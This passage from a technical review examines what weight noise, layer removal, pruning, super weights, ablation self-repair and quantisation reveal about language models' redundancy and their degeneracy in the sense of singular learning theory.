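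Their main evidence is a method that learns one vector per layer and adds the same vector to the model's internal activity for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, it raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, reached 74.5% but trained about a hundred times as many parameters.

On this view, random noise produces an expert when it pushes the activity into a region where the ability appears, so wider regions should yield more experts. To measure width, Gröger and colleagues stretched, shrank and rotated a learned push, then counted how many altered versions kept at least half of the original's benefit.

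They then repeated the random search on a smaller scale. For each model they drew 300 noisy copies at each of several noise strengths, kept the 20 that did best on 32 test items, and retested these on 64 new ones. A copy counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 points in the retest.

On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of the 18 models, and on average 20% of the retested copies qualified. Passing the retest is better evidence that a copy is an expert than a high score on the questions used to select it. Qwen2.5-3B tied for the highest share, at 87%. Gan and Isola traced most of the improvement in that model to formatting, so some of its experts may only be better at presenting their answers.

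The prediction about width came from nine other behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the last word of the input. Here only 1.3% of the retested copies were experts. The search found at least one expert in 17% of the model-behaviour pairs with the widest regions and in none of those with the narrowest. In the eight models where it found any experts, the rank correlation between width and the share of experts was 0.43.

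The result fits the explanation, but it rests on only 12 successful combinations out of 162. Gröger and colleagues also found that regions were wider for behaviours that the learned push produced more strongly. Some behaviours may be easier to bring out, which would make their regions wider and their experts more common without one causing the other.

Their explanation is compatible with the results from output bias, because a fixed bias on the output scores is also a constant push, applied at the last step. Both findings suggest that noise helps by changing which existing abilities or habits a model uses, and neither gives evidence that noise adds new ones.

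### Robust to noise, and improved by it

A model can be robust to noise and also be improved by it. Chen and colleagues studied how a typical noisy copy behaves, whereas Gan and Isola searched many noisy copies for the best one.

Random noise can leave a model's average loss nearly unchanged and still improve the model on one task. Gan and Isola point out that pretraining averages over many tasks, so its loss can be flat where the loss on each task is not. For example, a model with one weight x might have two tasks, with losses (x − 1)² and (x + 1)². The average loss is x² + 1, which is lowest at x = 0. Moving to x = 0.1 raises the average only from 1 to 1.01, but lowers the first task's loss to 0.81 and raises the second's to 1.21.

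Neither property measures degeneracy in the sense of singular learning theory. Tolerance of weak noise depends on the total curvature, so even a regular model can tolerate it if its loss curves gently enough. The quadratic rise in the small GPT-2 model's loss doesn't show that the model is regular, for the same reason that a slope of d/2 in the volume measurements doesn't. Plateaus in right-or-wrong scores aren't good evidence of degeneracy either, because they can appear where the loss is curved.

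If small random changes to the weights lower the loss on a task, the model isn't at a minimum for that task, so the local learning coefficient, which is defined only at minima, doesn't apply. A high solution density therefore can't mean that the model is a highly degenerate solution to the task.

Urdshals and colleagues compared noise tolerance with the estimated coefficient more directly in language models. They took models at different points in training and increased the noise until the loss had risen by 0.5. When they scaled the noise to the size of each weight, models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less of it, as expected if a higher coefficient means less freedom to move. The relationship was less clear when they used the same σ for every weight, and they suspect the changing size of the weights was responsible. Most experiments on noisy language models, including those on plateaus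 and solution density, used the same σ for every weight.

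## What does deleting or coarsening parts of a network show?

Random noise changes every weight a little. Researchers can also damage a network in a structured way, by resetting a layer, removing layers, setting chosen weights to zero or rounding all the weights to a coarse grid. If the network still performs well, it can do the tested task without whatever they took away, as long as the rest stays intact. Several experiments show that the missing part may still have contributed to the original network's performance.

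### Putting a layer back to its starting weights

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) saved the initial random weights of image classifiers. After training, they reset one layer to its initial weights, left the others unchanged and measured the test error without retraining. In a separate test, they gave the layer fresh random weights from the same distribution.

In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained to classify handwritten digits, replacing any one layer's weights with fresh random ones reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting a layer to its starting weights greatly reduced accuracy for the first layer but hardly affected it for the others. Since both sets of weights are equally random, the difference must come from the rest of the network, which had adapted to the layer's starting weights. A harmless reset therefore shows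 that the network didn't need the changes training made to that layer, but it doesn't show that the network could do without the layer.

The number of layers that tolerated a reset increased with network width and decreased with task difficulty. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not predict whether it would tolerate a reset.

Residual networks add each block's output to its input, so most of the signal can bypass a block. In a 152-layer residual network, resetting one block raised the error on average from 8.54% to 8.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.74% to 32.42% on ImageNet. These averages exclude the first block of each stage, where the signal changes shape and cannot bypass the block unchanged.

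Resetting several blocks together can badly damage a network even when resetting any one of them is harmless. When Zhang and colleagues reset all of these blocks at once, the deeper networks failed, though they performed much better when only every other block was reset. So we can't count all the weights in the individually harmless layers as unused. Training the 152-layer network without these blocks from the start gave errors of 9.23% on CIFAR-10 and 41.50% on ImageNet, so the blocks were barely needed for CIFAR-10, the easier task, but were needed for ImageNet.

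### Removing layers from a language model

A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total called the residual stream. Removing a layer has the same effect as setting its output weights to zero, because either way the next layer receives the stream as it was before the removed layer. If that layer changed the stream only slightly, removing it should do little harm.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this idea to choose which layers to remove. They measured the angle between the stream before and after each run of consecutive layers, removed the run with the smallest angle, and then "healed" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on web text. The table shows how much they could remove before scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to the level of random guessing.

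| Model | Share of layers removed at the collapse |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed layers without retraining. They ranked layers by "Block Influence", which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer. The results differed greatly between tasks such as MMLU and XSum, a summarising task.

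| Model | Weights removed | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 27.1% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 24.6% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 24.2% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 24.7% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The smaller Llama model kept nearly all of its MMLU score when a quarter of the model was removed, but it lost the ability to summarise. Testing only on MMLU would have made that quarter seem redundant.

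Both groups found that the deeper layers, apart from the last, change the stream least. One explanation, summarised in *Void in Language Models* (2025), is that most language models give each layer a rescaled copy of the stream but let the stream itself keep growing. A layer that adds a perpendicular vector of length 5 to a stream of length 10 has a Block Influence of 0.11. If the stream has grown to length 100, the same addition scores 0.001. A low score therefore means a layer's contribution is small relative to the total, but a small contribution can still change which of two closely scored answers the model gives.

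*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) supports a more limited version of the redundancy claim. Skipping a layer in the second half of a model had little effect on what the later layers computed, but nearly all layers mattered for the model's next token. The deep layers therefore seem to work more in parallel than by building on one another's results. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar under-use of depth in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, across training methods and levels of task difficulty, but reports that its measures are somewhat unstable.

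### Reasoning breaks sooner

Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B began to lose accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on a common-sense test as soon as they removed any layers. The healed models' loss on ordinary text also rose steadily, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. As with random noise, part of the plateau in MMLU accuracy comes from scoring answers as right or wrong.

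Long answers could be fragile simply because each extra step is another chance to go wrong, as with random noise. Gromov and colleagues tested this by having the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and again found a plateau. They concluded that deep layers matter for reasoning rather than for long answers as such. But the intact model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so its written reasoning wasn't contributing much.

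Later work focuses more on generation. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in different ways. Removing middle or deep layers caused large drops when the models had to write their answers, but not when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even one or two layers can ruin a model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning while its knowledge scores stay stable, and that supervised fine-tuning doesn't restore this ability. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), methods that recover part of the lost ability typically need billions of tokens of training data.

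According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), Kim and others found in 2026 that the layers that look redundant in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to pick them. A claim that a layer is redundant is therefore incomplete unless it names the task.

### Many weights can go, but a few cannot

Pruning sets individual weights to zero. Ajay Jaiswal and others found in 2023 that pretrained transformers tolerate losing 30 to 50% of their weights without retraining, but that performance collapses beyond a sharp threshold. The simplest method removes the smallest weights. Sun et al., in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, got much better results by multiplying each weight's size by the size of its input and removing the weights with the lowest products. A weight of 0.01 with an input of 100 contributes 1 to the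 sum, and a weight of 0.5 with an input of 0.1 contributes 0.05, so removing the smaller weight would do more damage.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting one particular weight of Llama-7B to zero cut its average score on seven tasks from 70.1% to 35.1%. Setting 7,000 other weights to zero, including some larger than this one, cut it only to 69.2%. They call such a weight a "super weight", and most models they examined have no more than three. Similarly, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that, in models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, a very small number of those subnetworks play a pivotal role.

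A super weight sits in an early layer and multiplies an input that is already large. This produces a huge value in the residual stream, which reaches the later layers at the same position whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shifts Llama-7B's predictions towards very common words. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight the most likely word is "the", at 9.0%.

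*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two super weights raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, from 13 to 47,951. No weight in that model is larger than about 0.83, so zeroing two of them moved the weights a distance of at most 1.2. Gaussian noise of width 0.001 would move the weights a distance of about 36, but it would change each super weight by only about 0.001.

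The same researchers zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, found no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they chose the weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues look for spikes in the activity that a weight produces. The result shows that size is a poor way to find super weights, but not whether the five models have any.

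### Lost knowledge or a disturbed scale?

Yu and colleagues removed a super weight from Llama-7B but restored the huge value it normally produces in the stream. Restoring that value raised the average score from 35% to about 50%, so its absence had caused roughly 42% of the damage. The value is the same for every prompt and therefore carries no information about the question. The rest of the damage must come from the weight's other effects. The drop in score after removing the weight therefore doesn't show that it stores half of what Llama-7B knows.

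When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, the model became useless for writing text but kept much of its knowledge. Its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. Its accuracy on easy science questions, where it only had to rank four options, fell from 73.3% to 60.5%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Healing can also separate the two kinds of damage. Gromov and colleagues tried removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring angles. Llama-2 70B's scores fell quickly towards the level of guessing, but a short round of fine-tuning brought them almost level with those of the angle-based method. The fine-tuning used at most 328 million tokens of general web text, so it probably repaired the mismatch between layers that had not been adjacent, rather than teaching the model the answers again. A failure to recover would be weaker evidence that the deletion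 removed knowledge, because the fine-tuning may only have been too short or used the wrong data.

### When other parts compensate

A part can also matter more than its removal suggests. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right answer, the network still answers correctly with one removed but fails with both removed, so testing the heads one at a time would make both look unnecessary.

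*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer of a language model can cause another layer to compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might make it robust to losing them. The study also found that some late layers reduce the probability of the model's most likely token.

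*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes much of the apparent repair to parts of the undamaged model that already counteract other parts. If head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and head B reads A's output and subtracts a third of it, the net gain is 2. Removing A also removes B's subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. B follows the same rule throughout, even though it appears to make up for part of the loss. In a well-studied task where a model must supply the right one of two names, all seven heads that followed the study's rule counteracted other parts in this way.

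Rescaling the stream can create the same impression. If three perpendicular contributions to the stream have lengths 3, 1 and 1, rescaling their sum to length 1 shrinks each of the shorter ones to 0.30. If a researcher deletes the longest before the rescaling, each of the other two has length 0.71 afterward, although the parts that produce them have not changed. Rushing and Nanda attribute some self-repair to this rescaling and some to a small number of neurons.

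How researchers disable parts of a network can also affect which parts appear necessary for a task. Setting a part's activity to zero may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers often replace the activity with its average.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest point on a grid. Four bits allow at most 16 values. Rounding changes nearly every weight, as noise does, but the grid's spacing limits each change.

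A few large weights can make the grid too coarse for the rest. Suppose most weights are around 0.02 and the largest is 0.83. Fifteen evenly spaced values from −0.83 to 0.83 are 0.12 apart, so nearly all the weights round to zero. A grid from −0.07 to 0.07 has a spacing of 0.01, which suits most weights but clips the largest to 0.07. If that is a super weight, the model may collapse for a reason unrelated to the precision of the other weights. Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding works much better if one keeps the super weight exact and clips the other outliers.

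Rounding, like removing layers, seems safest on easy tasks. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Models could keep their full accuracy with weights stored in 4 bits and activations in 16, or with both in 8, but using fewer bits brought a significant risk of losing accuracy. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found that performance fell by only 7.16% on average on GSM8K, but that models often failed completely on the much harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Rounding harmed smaller models more than larger ones.

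Rounding a model's weights can also change it in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, such as how many tokens it needs to reach the same answer. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that models with low-bit weights tend to write more tokens to reach an answer the original model could already find, whereas *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* had reported no increase in length. It is not yet clear which result is more general.

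### From basin volume to bits per weight

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument suggests that a network in a wider basin should tolerate a coarser grid. Urdshals and colleagues express this with the local learning coefficient, λ. A grid with spacing h divides the space of d weights into cells of volume h^d. If a cell may be no larger than the basin, whose volume is roughly ε^λ at loss tolerance ε, then the number of bits per weight is about

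(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

At a tolerance of 0.001, a regular model (λ = d/2) needs about 5 bits per weight, while a degenerate one with λ = d/10 needs about 1 bit.

They also prove that some code can transmit n examples in a message about λ log n longer than the best possible code would need. This code gives shorter codewords to functions that occupy more volume in parameter space. Ordinary rounding doesn't do this, so the theorem can't be used to predict how well a rounded network will work.

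A grid cell can have a smaller volume than the basin and still not fit inside it. The earlier ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 10 and 0.1, has the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.13. But rounding errors behave roughly like random noise, and they would typically move the weights outside the ellipsoid at any grid spacing above about 0.015. The narrow directions limit the spacing, so rounding needs about three more bits per weight than you would calculate from the volume alone.

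### Does the learning coefficient predict compressibility?

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. For each checkpoint, they compared the estimated λ with the smallest number of grid levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimates needed more levels. After the researchers left out some checkpoints, straight lines fitted the results with R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

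This is encouraging evidence that the estimates measure something real in large models, but it is a poor test of the formula. The formula predicts that the number of bits (the logarithm of the number of levels) should rise in a straight line, whereas the fits use the number of levels itself. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds, and for the largest model an estimate of 500 would mean less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, though even a grid with two values takes one bit. The constant in the volume law must therefore account for nearly all the precision these models need.

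Training time could also produce much of the correlation, because both the estimate and the number of levels generally rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted the number of levels against the training step.

Ordinary curvature might also explain why the estimate and the damage from rounding rise together. The experiments used a tether of γ = 300 and nβ = 30, so a perfect sampler would give a quadratic direction of curvature κ a contribution of ½ × κ/(κ + 10), instead of ½. The contribution is 0.495 for a curvature of 1,000 but only 0.045 for a curvature of 1. For gently curved directions, the estimate therefore mostly measures curvature. The damage from fine rounding also depends on total curvature, so the two could rise together even in a model with no degeneracy. A stronger test would compare different networks after the same amount of training,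 with total curvature as a rival predictor.

The link was looser for other kinds of compression. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher estimates of λ mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend flattened late in the training of the 6.9-billion-weight model. They also removed random attention heads and retrained for 1,000 steps, but the resulting loss curves were too irregular to compare with λ. It makes sense that the link was closest for rounding, because rounding keeps the weights near the trained solution, where the estimator takes its samples, while removing a head moves them far outside the sampled region.
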